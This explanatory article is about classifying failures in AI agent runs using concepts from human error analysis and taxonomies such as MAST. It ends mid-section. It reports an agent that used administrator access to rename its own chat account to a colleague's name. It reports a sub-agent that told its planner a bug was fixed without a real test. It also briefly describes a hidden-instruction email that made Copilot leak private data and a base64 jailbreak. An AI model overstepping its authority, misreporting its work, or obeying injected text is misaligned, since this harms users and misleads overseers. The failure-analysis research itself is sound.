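# Classifying failures in AI agent runs by cause: lessons from human error analysis

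## Agent runs, failures and the task of coding them

In work on AI agents, failure coding means reading the record of a run and labeling what went wrong. Developers use the labels to decide what to repair, and researchers count them to describe how a system tends to fail. The practice is new for AI agents, but accident investigators and psychologists who study human error have coded failures for decades and have run into most of the same difficulties.

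### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, planning and acting with little human help. It is built around a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. The model alone cannot open a file or send a message. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the text that the model reads at each step, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, keeps track of state, and feeds back results and error messages. It ends the run when the agent declares that it has finished or when the run reaches a time limit or cost cap. Many papers call this software the scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does too, and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that hosts a test and grades it.

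The harness matters to any account of failure because nobody observes the model without one. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and harness together. Changing the harness can have a large effect on results. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on a common set of command-line tasks and found that GPT-5 passed 34% of them with one harness and 45% with another.

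A trajectory is the full record of a run's messages, reasoning, actions, tool results and final output, in order. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as the sequence *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, where each *x* is the state of the agent and its environment, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the result the agent observed. A reader can see only part of the state and must infer the rest from the actions and observations. The trajectory differs from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

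Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing agents, score each trajectory as pass or fail and report the share of passes. A developer cannot work out from that share what to repair. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a low score may reflect something the model cannot do or a bottleneck in the harness, and those call for different work by different people. It may also reflect a fault in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

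Genuine failures also differ in severity. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository both score zero, but a company deciding whether to deploy them would hardly consider the failures equally serious.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Someone therefore has to judge what the fault was, and two competent investigators may judge differently.

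Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure is a violation of the specification. They give the specification four parts, *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*): the result *G* that must hold at the end, the conditions *I* that must stay true along the way, the actions *A* that the agent may take, and the budget *B*. An agent can therefore reach *G* and still fail by doing something outside *A*. An agent that discloses private data without permission has failed, whatever its final answer. A malformed tool call that the agent notices and corrects is an error but not a failure.

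Which term applies also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the vocabulary to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. When a tool server responds too late or with unusable data, that is a failure of the server and an external fault for the agent that called it. A coder who labels a failed run "tool failure" has described only the server and still has to establish how the agent handled the bad response.

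Many errors never lead to a failure. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them; the rest contained no observable mistake. Visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but the agent responded to at least one such sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Listing every error in a failed run is therefore not enough to explain the failure, because a successful run might yield a similar list.

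### What coders do

In this field, a coder is a person or a model that reads a trajectory and assigns labels to it; the term is unrelated to programming. Coders work from a codebook, a document that contains definitions of the labels, rules for deciding between them, and examples.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how three coders independently read failed runs from retail customer service, fault diagnosis in cloud services, and open-ended tasks with web pages and files. The coders marked every step at which the agent was not making progress towards a correct outcome, even if it later recovered. For each mark they noted the step number, a short description close to the text of the record, and a reason. Then they picked one critical step per run, the earliest problem in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover.

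The coders built the categories from these notes. They compared new descriptions with old ones, merged those that belonged together, and continued until further runs produced no new kinds of problem. They then froze the definitions of the nine categories and applied them to the remaining runs, using a checklist of yes/no questions for close cases. For example, to decide whether an agent departed from a good plan or followed a bad one, the coder asks whether the plan was correct.

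Coding the runs is slow. Each run took a coder between 20 and 24 minutes on average, and all 170 took 62.5 hours. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which problem was critical. In the 44 runs on web and file tasks, the coders marked 295 problems, nearly seven per run, and had to name one per run as critical.

Researchers increasingly give part of the reading to a model because it is so much work. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels with supporting evidence, then two people read the complete trajectory and settled every label. Wang and colleagues had Claude code 95 failed runs alone, with a fresh instance for each trajectory. They required each label that refers to a step to cite a place in the record so that a reader can check it, but they do not report how well human coders agreed, so their counts should carry less weight.

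### Three questions behind one label

A failure label may describe what an observer saw, where the trouble began, or why it happened. These can differ widely, as in a case from Zhao and colleagues. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's directory failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as though the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

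An observer saw Git's error message at step 23, but the trouble began at step 2. It happened because the agent took a lack of output to mean success and did not check which directory it was in. A coder could defend labelling this run "Git error", "wrong directory" or "unverified assumption", since all three are accurate.

The gap between the decisive error and the first visible sign of trouble is wide in this run, but some gap is normal. Across 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues placed the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure, at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Finding the decisive step doesn't identify the cause, because, as they stress, the same observable error can arise from very different causes. In the website case, Git would have printed the same message if whoever set up the task had forgotten to create the repository, and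 the agent would then have been blameless. Human error researchers call the visible form of an error its phenotype and the process behind it its genotype.

One remedy is to give each question its own field. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates the mechanism of a failure, the source responsible for it, and its place in the workflow. Coders label the place as the point where the defect entered if the record contains evidence of that point, and otherwise as the point where it first became visible. This rule is sensible when the record is incomplete, but the labels can then mix origins with symptoms, and anyone who counts them needs to know which are which.

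### The Alex Turner run

One run shows all of these difficulties together. It comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that imitates a software company, with internal websites, a chat service, and colleagues played by language models. The agent ran on Amazon Nova Pro, a model long since surpassed, so the run is a poor guide to what agents can do now. It is useful for seeing how the steps connect. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the run from the released trajectory.

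The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the page for managing user accounts with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The staff directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed one address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and tried two web searches, all without success. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote a message that began "Hi Alex" and asked for the repository's address.

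From then on, the agent replied to every prompt to continue, 81 in all, by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, started no server, and never restored the name on the account. The trajectory holds 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, changing the account name and sending the message to Mike Chen, had any effect outside the agent.

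In dependable computing terms, the candidate fault is the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. The errors include the false entry in the directory and the agent's working assumption that it had asked Alex Turner. The run failed in two ways. The agent did not deliver the result, and it changed a user account, which it had no authority to do in this task.

A coder could give this run any of three labels. "Task derailment", a category in one current taxonomy, fits because the agent left its task to edit user accounts. "Wrong recipient" fits because the question went to Mike Chen, and "endless waiting" fits too. A developer who receives any one of these labels still does not know what to fix. "Task derailment" suggests no repair. "Wrong recipient" suggests checking the addressee, which might have stopped the message but would have left two Alex Turners in the directory,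 one of them the agent. "Endless waiting" suggests limiting repeated turns, but that alone would only have made the run fail sooner.

Wang and colleagues propose three controls: blocking writes to the directory when a task only needs to read it, comparing the intended recipient with the actual conversation partner, and calling for help after a set number of identical waiting turns. They add that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would not have helped, because the account would have stayed renamed. These judgements come from reading the record, and nobody has rerun the task with the controls in place. The record also does not show why the agent chose to rename an account. One possible cause is the model's poor judgement. Another is the administrator's login, which made the change possible and which a developer could remove without changing the model.

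### What the labels have to achieve

To guide repairs, a label must name a cause, or at least a candidate cause, that someone can act on, and "endless waiting" does not.

Coders must also agree, because otherwise a label depends on who read the run. Published accounts of the Alex Turner run differ even on the basic facts. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that renamed "another user", whereas Wang and colleagues found in the trajectory that it had renamed itself. Careful readers who disagree about what an agent did can also disagree about why, so researchers measure agreement between coders with statistics that allow for chance agreement.

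Finally, counts must be comparable across systems, which requires a common rule for what to count. In the Alex Turner run, for example, a coder could record the waiting as one event or as 81. Barke and colleagues mark every point without progress before choosing a critical one, while Zhao and colleagues assign one decisive error to each failed run. If one agent's failures were counted the first way and another's the second, the difference between the counts would mostly reflect the rules.

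## Manifestation and cause: the phenotype and genotype of an error

In 1993 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel borrowed the words "phenotype" and "genotype" from genetics to distinguish the visible form of an error from the process or condition behind it, which an analyst has to infer. He complained that few classifications keep the two apart. A mixed list might make an investigator choose between "acted too late", which can be checked against a clock, and "did not pay attention", which has to be inferred. Totals of these choices mix observations and guesses in unknown proportions.

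Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, accepts the distinction but warns that even describing a phenotype involves a judgement. Suppose a power plant operator opens valve X at a certain time. That counts as an error only when someone applies a standard, in this case that valve X should have stayed closed. "Wrongly opened valve X" therefore includes a judgement even though it doesn't mention a cause. People can easily overlook the standard when they all agree on it. The causes may lie inside the operator, who perhaps meant to open valve Y, or outside, in two switches placed close together in a dim room.

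### Hollnagel's phenotypes

*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) sets out Hollnagel's list. The list starts from nine "zero-order" phenotypes, each of which an observer can detect by comparing a single action with a plan. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Zero-order phenotype | What the observer sees | How it might look in an agent run |
|---|---|---|
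| Premature start | An action starts too early | Querying a database while the import is still running |
| Delayed start | An action starts too late | Requesting approval after the deadline |
| Premature finish | An action stops too soon | Reading one page of a ten-page result |
| Delayed completion | An action stops too late | Leaving a test server running for hours |
| Omission | A planned action does not happen | Never saving the edited file |
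| Jump forward | An action that belongs later happens now | Deploying code before testing it |
| Jump backward | An earlier action happens again | Reinstalling packages halfway through testing |
| Repetition | The last action happens again | Running the same search twice in a row |
| Intrusion | An unplanned action happens | Editing a file unrelated to the task |

First-order phenotypes are combinations of these. Suppose the plan is A, B, C, D and the observer sees A, C, B, D. The run skips ahead from A to C and then jumps back to B, and the two deviations together make a reversal. If B had never appeared, the skip would have been an omission. A coder therefore sometimes has to read past a deviation before labeling it.

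The other first-order phenotypes work similarly. Several unplanned actions in a row are a spurious intrusion, or a capture if they belong to another sequence. In side tracking, one part of a plan replaces another. In place losing, skips and jumps leave the planned actions in arbitrary order. Time compression is a series of premature starts or finishes. The list also includes plain skips, forward or backward, and recovery, in which the person goes back and performs the actions omitted earlier, though recovery is hardly a failure. Hollnagel also mentioned second-order phenotypes, built from first-order ones, but did not specify them.

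Each of these presupposes a normative plan, a statement of what the person should have done and when. In Bolton's running example, a user prepares a coffee machine by switching on the power, adding water, placing a mug and inserting a pod. The user can do these four steps in any order, so there are 24 correct sequences. An analyst who took one of them as the plan would find jumps and reversals in the other 23.

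### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The best-known genotypes come from the psychologist James Reason, who published the Generic Error Modelling System in 1990. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*, Reason reaches the main categories by asking whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, in which the person does something other than intended, or a lapse, in which memory fails. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake.

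Reason placed these errors on three levels of performance that the engineer Jens Rasmussen had described. At the skill level, people carry out practised routines with little conscious control. Errors here are slips, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams for 0.5, or lapses, such as a nurse giving a dose late. At the rule level, people recognise a familiar kind of problem and apply a rule they already have. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. At the knowledge level, the situation is new and people have to work out what to do. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake, but might prescribe exactly the same wrong dose as the physician who used the wrong formula.

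Reason divided slips into further modes of failure, though Bolton calls the boundaries between them fuzzy. In perceptual confusion, for instance, someone performs the correct action on the wrong target because it looks like the right one. Omission, repetition and reversal are slips that come from checking on oneself at the wrong moment. These three also appear among Hollnagel's phenotypes, so the leading classification of causes contains some of the mixing of manifestation and cause that Hollnagel complained about.

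### Separate fields for separate layers

In *Development and application of a human error identification tool*, Shorrock and Kirwan (2002) separated an error's manifestation from its causes in TRACEr, a technique for analysing the errors of air traffic controllers. Suppose a controller fails to respond to a visual alert. The external error mode is an omission. The internal error mode identifies the mental function that failed. The controller may not have seen the alert, which is a failure of perception, or may have seen it and decided not to act. The psychological error mechanism explains why that function failed. A controller might miss an alert while fixated on another part of the display, or ignore it on the assumption that it was a false alarm. Further fields cover the information involved and the conditions at the time, such as heavy traffic or noise.

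The analyst can then classify an error only as far as the evidence allows. TRACEr's procedure includes a check on whether there is enough information to assign a psychological mechanism. If there isn't, the analyst leaves that field empty but still records the error as an omission. Shorrock and Kirwan saw little value in external modes as descriptions and used them mainly as prompts for predicting errors. External modes are more useful as descriptions of agent runs, because they are often the only layer that can be determined from the record.

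Hollnagel turned the 1993 distinction into a working method in 1998. A summary, *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, groups the observable error modes under eight headings: timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed. Genotypes are in separate, linked groups, and many are external to the person who acted, including equipment, procedures, interfaces, communication, training and working conditions. This suits agents well, since the harness, the tools and the task description are all possible causes. HFACS, a scheme from aviation, extends the range of causes to supervisors and the organisation.

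Bolton objects that using two classifications side by side does not explain how they connect, and offers a formal link. The task model treats each activity as a small machine with three states: Ready, Executing and Done. In the simplest case, an activity may correctly start only if

*S* ∧ *P* ∧ ¬*C*,

where *S* means that the activity's turn has come, *P* that its preconditions hold, and *C* that its goal is already complete. A person who starts it at any other time commits an intrusion, and the type of intrusion depends on the condition that failed:

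- If only *S* is false, it is a capture intrusion: the person lost track of the position in the task.
- If only *P* is false, it is a premature intrusion: the person overlooked the state of the equipment. (For activities that repeat, the condition for repeating must be false too.)
- If only *C* is out of order, it is a completed intrusion: the person did not register that the work was done.

In the coffee example, brewing requires that the mug is not already full. A user who starts brewing with a full mug has not attended to the mug. Similar rules cover omissions, restarts and delays. These rules trace a deviation to a precise candidate cause, but only for people who know the task and execute it badly. They cover attentional slips but not mistakes, where the person's plan itself was wrong.

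### Phenotypes in the Alex Turner run

The task in which the agent had to ask Alex Turner for a repository's location implies a simple plan: find Turner in the chat, ask, copy the repository, start the server and finish. The run that Wang and colleagues reconstructed compares with that plan as follows.

| What the agent did | 1993 phenotype | CREAM error mode |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed its own account "Alex Turner" | Intrusion | Sequence: intrusion |
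| Guessed two addresses and ran two web searches | Spurious intrusion | Sequence: intrusion |
| Sent Alex Turner's message to Mike Chen | Omission plus intrusion | Object: wrong object |
| Replied 81 times that it was waiting | Repetition | Sequence: repetition |
| Never copied the repository or started the server | Two omissions | Timing: omission |

Some of these codes depend on how strictly the coder reads the task. A sensible employee might try the company wiki before asking a colleague, and if the plan allows this, the guessed addresses are not intrusions. Renaming the account could also count as side tracking, since the agent created a second Alex Turner instead of finding the first.

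The 1993 list covers whether and when an action happens, but not its object. The misdirected message therefore has to be recorded as two events, an omission because the agent did not write to Alex Turner, and an intrusion because it wrote to Mike Chen without any reason in the plan. Both are true, but they obscure the fact that the agent took a single action in which only the recipient was wrong. A developer who saw a separate omission and intrusion might not think to check the addressee.

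CREAM fills this gap with the mode "wrong object", and TRACEr has "right action on wrong object". CREAM also adds force, distance and direction, which are less useful here because they suit levers and valves better than typed commands.

Even a better phenotype does not identify the cause of an error. In one task from *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with personal apps, the user wants to message a supervisor, Song Ke, to request leave. The agent's context contained Song Ke's user ID for Lark, a workplace app, but the agent sent the message through a different app, WeCom, to a recipient it had made up. This error is also a wrong object, and *MCP-Persona* attributes it to acting without exploring the environment for missing details. In the Alex Turner run, the recipient was real, and the message header showed who it was. Reason's "perceptual confusion" would be a poor guess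 for either case, since nothing suggests that the agent confused two similar targets.

### Many causes for one phenotype, and the reverse

A phenotype such as repetition can reveal little about its cause. An agent may run the same search over and over because the harness has cut the earlier results from the model's input, so nothing there shows that the search has already happened. The harness may instead lack a stop condition and prompt the agent to continue no matter what it replies. Or the search tool may return a bare "error", which gives no indication of what to change. The repair is to keep the results in the first case, end stalled runs in the second, and write a better error message in the third.

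A coder can often narrow down the possible causes by checking the model's input at the repeated step. In the Alex Turner run, the agent kept mentioning the reply it was waiting for, which is evidence against lost context. A missing stop condition explains why the waiting lasted 81 turns, but the agent started waiting because it falsely believed that Alex Turner had received the question.

Omissions are at least as varied. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists four stages at which they can originate: someone may leave the action out of the plan, forget the intention, skip the action during execution, or fail to notice its absence when checking progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent case of the last kind, in which nobody noticed that a planned test had not taken place. HyperAgent was fixing a plotting library's slider, which blocked other controls. One sub-agent ran a test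 script that opened a window for a person to operate, so the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The sub-agent still told the planning agent that the problem was resolved, though it added at the end of its report that the output was "just an example". The planner accepted this as a test result and closed the task.

One genotype can also produce opposite phenotypes. In Reason's example, a person returning to a task after an interruption may skip a step because they think they had got further than they had, or repeat one because they think they had not got as far. An agent can make the same errors when its harness condenses a long history. It may repeat a finished step that the summary leaves out, or skip a planned step that the summary lists as finished. A table of phenotypes would show omission and repetition as separate problems, even though faulty summaries caused both.

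Grouping failures by mechanism can help in such cases. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues silent failures in an agent system in daily use. Its operators first sorted the failures by the job or file concerned, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanisms kept turning up in unrelated jobs. One was a copied piece of code that suppressed error messages, and a single scan for it protected every job. "Mechanism" here means how an error escaped notice, which is only part of how it arose. The two operators, one human and one AI, did all the classifying themselves, so the scheme's stability is little evidence of whether outsiders would apply it in the same way.

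Researchers also can't infer the number of causes from the number of categories in a scheme. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates the failures that researchers observe, the categories they sort those failures into, the hidden failure modes that produced the failures, and the interventions that might help. Researchers can count only the categories, and that count depends on how finely they divide the failures.

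### Tasks with many acceptable plans

Task models like Bolton's can allow several correct routes. One operator requires all parts of an activity in any order, another requires exactly one of several, and others make every part optional. An error is then any behavior the model doesn't permit. But someone has to write the model, which is feasible for a coffee machine but not for fixing a bug or researching a market, because nobody can list every acceptable way to do those.

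A coder can instead use the constraints that any acceptable plan must respect. The four-part specification from Wang and colleagues supplies some of them, namely the required result, the conditions to preserve, the authorised actions and the budget. An action outside the agent's authority is an intrusion under any plan, and a required result that never appears implies an omission somewhere. Deploying untested code is a jump forward if the task requires testing first. Repetition needs a narrower definition, such as taking the same action again when nothing has happened that could change the result. Reversals and jumps have no meaning for steps that do not depend on each other.

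This leaves many cases where the phenotype itself is open to dispute. Massaiu points out that without agreed criteria, every wrong action is also an omission of something else. If an agent writes its own file parser, one coder may see no error while another sees an omission, because the agent did not use the standard library. Both may have seen the same behaviour but had different plans in mind for the agent.

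### Dekker's objection

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that error classifications often rename errors without explaining them. Dekker, in *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, groups them with the punishment of individuals as relics of an old view of human error. Applied to a missed alert, the argument runs as follows:

1. An investigator observes that an operator did not respond to an alert.
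2. The investigator records a cause, "loss of attention", which nobody observed.
3. The only evidence for the loss of attention is that the operator did not respond.
4. If so, the investigator would have recorded the same cause whenever an operator failed to respond, and recording it adds no information.
5. "Loss of attention" is therefore another name for the missed response, and a count of such labels is a count of missed responses.

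The argument is valid, and people who classify agent runs should worry about it. Xu and colleagues classified the renaming of the account as "deceiving oneself" and attributed it to the agent creating a shortcut because it could not find the right person. But in the trajectory that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had hardly looked for Alex Turner when it changed the name, and had not yet tried the wiki or the web. The explanation roughly fits the behaviour, but the order of events gives it little support.

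The objection also applies to the formal taxonomy in Bolton. The missed condition can be deduced from the deviation and the task model, but not why the user missed it. A user who starts brewing with a full mug may not have looked at it, may have looked and misjudged it, or may not have known that it mattered, so "did not attend to the mug" is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

The third premise is the weak one, because it is true of some investigations and false of others. A genotype needs evidence beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain, and agent runs can often supply it. If a coder suspects that an agent repeated a search because the harness had deleted the earlier results, the saved input at that step will show whether the results were there. The claim is an explanation because this check could show it to be false. Replaying the run without the suspected cause can provide further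 evidence.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example in which the evidence needed to identify the cause is missing. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The leak looks the same either way, so deciding between the two would require activity logs and reasoning traces that Microsoft has not made public. Without that evidence, an honest record of the incident would leave the cause blank.

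A suspected cause is also better supported if it predicts new behaviour. Some models refuse harmful requests in plain English but comply when the same requests are written in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues treat this as a failure of understanding. That label alone does little more than restate the result, but it becomes more informative if it predicts similar failures when the request is disguised in other ways. Ezell and colleagues also connect it with evidence that models can succeed at a task in English and fail at it in another language.

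None of this answers the wider complaint in Dekker's *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* that counting errors creates an illusion of rationality and control and may not lead to improvements. A developer could have good evidence for every cause in a table and still learn little about why most runs succeed.

### Whether human categories fit language models

Calling an action a "slip" assumes that it departed from an intention, and intention is hard to define even for people. The psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, and a mistake as an inappropriate intention. Massaiu shows that "intention" means the expected outcome of a plan in the first definition and the plan itself in the second.

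With an agent, the nearest observable substitute is what it wrote before or while acting. The message to Mike Chen began "Hi Alex", which is evidence, apart from the choice of recipient, that the text was meant for someone else. This looks like a slip. The renaming looks more like a mistake, or a violation, because the agent carried it out over several consistent actions. Such comparisons are useful as long as "slip" means only that an action did not match a stated aim. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

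The psychological explanation is harder to apply to AI agents. Human slips occur mostly in familiar routines, when habit takes over while attention is elsewhere, and Rasmussen's levels depend on a difference between automatic and deliberate control. A language model generates a routine command and an unfamiliar plan by the same procedure, one token at a time. It may still make more errors of one kind in familiar tasks, but we would need to test models to establish that, because we can't infer it from calling an error a slip.

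Lapses are easier to trace to a cause. When a person forgets an instruction, the loss is hidden in memory, but an agent's harness may keep a record of exactly what it removed from the model's input. Wang and colleagues stress that losing information and failing to use it are different faults. Studies of memory and compression describe the first, where information disappears before the agent needs it. Studies of long inputs describe the second, where the information is present throughout but has no effect. A coder who has the saved inputs can tell which fault occurred. It is much harder to establish why a model ignored an instruction that was in its input, and calling the fault "inattention" does not explain it.

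Ezell and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining four kinds of cognitive error by the function that fails: observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of actions. They say that the categories do not assume human-like cognition and are meant to suggest hypotheses. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose an insecure form for card details, or leave out error handling. An investigator would look at a different part of the record for each kind of error. The labels do not explain why the function failed, and two of them may fit the same run. For example, an agent that duplicates existing code may never have opened the file, or may have read it without recognising what the code did.

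## Symptoms and causes in current agent failure taxonomies

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviewed 27 papers, collected more than sixty categories of agent failure, and merged them into six clusters. The best-known lists mix labels that describe a symptom, labels that give a location, such as the agent's memory or planning, and a few that name a cause. The names can mislead, so it is safer to go by the definitions.

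### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Several later schemes start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced it for systems in which several agents work together, such as ChatDev, which simulates a software company with a programmer, a reviewer and a chief executive.

Six experts read 150 trajectories from five systems that worked on programming and mathematics tasks. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts used grounded theory, which means they built categories from their descriptions of the failures instead of starting with a list, much as Barke and colleagues later did. They continued until further reading turned up nothing new. Three coders then applied the draft list of failure modes to five trajectories at a time, discussed their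 disagreements, and reworded, merged, added or dropped modes. After three rounds they had 14 modes in three categories. OpenAI's o1 then applied the finished list to 1,642 trajectories and could mark any number of modes in each.

Coders who begin by describing what they see in a transcript will mostly produce descriptions of behaviour. Cemri and colleagues call their failure modes "failure observation labels", although they also link each mode to the stage of a run where its root causes commonly emerge.

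### What the 14 modes describe

The table sorts the failure modes by their definitions, and some of the classifications are debatable. The percentages come from the October 2025 version of the paper. They add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labels, not of all runs.

| MAST mode | Share | What the definition describes |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Manifestation, judged against the task |
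| Disobey role specification | 1.5% | Manifestation, judged against the role |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Manifestation |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Mostly a cause: truncated context |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Cause, inferred from the agent carrying on |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Manifestation |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Manifestation: an omission |
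| Task derailment | 7.4% | Manifestation |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | Manifestation, if the agent clearly had the information |
| Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | Unclear: the missing response is visible, the disregard is not |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | Manifestation: text and action conflict |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Manifestation |
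| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Manifestation: an omission |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Manifestation |

Under this sorting, about 83% of the labels are manifestations, so the paper mostly reports how these systems fail, although the question in its title is why they fail.

The most common mode, step repetition, is a phenotype in Hollnagel's sense and is weak evidence on its own. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found step repetition at high rates in both successful and failed runs (71% and 59% with Gemini 3 Flash). Some repetition may simply be exploration. The paper's other figures are less trustworthy. The shares it reports for its own trajectories, including 44.2% for system design issues and 6.8% for failure to ask for clarification, exactly match those Cemri and colleagues published for different systems.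 They probably come from the earlier paper, yet *Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses them to justify its agent's design.

Loss of conversation history is nearer to a cause. Its definition begins with "unexpected context truncation", which happens in the harness and would be visible in the saved inputs. But a coder who has only the transcript sees an agent start over, which also fits "conversation reset". The two modes belong to different categories, so the same lines of a trajectory could be classified as a design problem or as a problem between agents.

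The label "unaware of termination conditions" goes further beyond the evidence. An agent that carries on after finishing may not know when to stop, or it may know but be unable to stop because the harness prompts it again whatever it replies. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the same behaviour "termination miss", which covers any agent that continues past the end of its task, whether or not it knows when to stop.

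Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes. If an agent lacks information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it. They present their fine-grained failure modes as the answer. More modes help only if the coder has evidence for choosing between them. Cemri and colleagues warn in an appendix that an automated coder may conflate different root causes when the symptoms are alike.

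One of the examples from Cemri and colleagues is hard to classify for this reason. An agent in charge of a phone app does not tell the supervising agent what format a username must have. The supervisor does not ask, and its logins fail repeatedly. They use the case to illustrate information withholding, but it fits failure to ask for clarification equally well, and the repeated logins look like step repetition.

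Whether a symptom counts as a failure can depend on whose standard applies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that represent different people or organisations and compares its failure modes with those in MAST. Some modes change meaning in this setting because an act can be faithful to one party but fail another. For example, a buyer's agent that doesn't tell the seller's agent its client's maximum price is withholding information, but it is also doing its job.

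### Causes in the category headings

Most of MAST's causal claims are in the headings that group its failure modes. Cemri and colleagues call the first category "system design issues" ("specification issues" in an earlier version of the paper) and describe its failures as originating in design decisions and in poor or ambiguous prompts. Step repetition is in this category, so a coder who has only seen an agent repeat itself also records a design fault, without further evidence.

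"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" lists three possible causes when an agent disobeys its task or role: the design of the system, the user's prompt, and the limits of the language model. In one test, ChatDev was asked for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. It did so again when the prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed list. The user's prompt is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't show whether the design or the model was responsible.

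One of their comparisons suggests that the model matters a good deal. They ran the same programming tasks in the same system, MetaGPT, with two language models. There were 39% fewer "system design" failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the design was the same. The point does not depend on the particular models, both of which are now old.

The defence is that a well-designed system should cope with vague prompts and imperfect models. This has some support, since clearer role descriptions alone raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user prompt. It is a sensible view of where developers should put their effort, but it does not establish that poor design caused any particular failure.

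Other researchers classify the same behaviour differently. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, lists action loops and premature termination under "reasoning and planning", on the grounds that the agent's thinking is at fault. Bi and colleagues list both under "control-flow". Cemri and colleagues put repetition under system design and premature termination under task verification. Researchers coding the same looping agent would therefore count a reasoning failure under the first scheme, a control-flow failure under the second and a system design failure under the third.

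### One critical step and nine categories

Barke and colleagues label each run by its critical step, the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run, earlier researchers had blamed a mistake by the agent that coordinates the others. That agent recovered by passing the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues instead mark a later step, where an agent made up a file path and the run became unrecoverable.

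Each critical step gets exactly one category, so the nine categories have to be mutually exclusive. They describe quite different sorts of thing:

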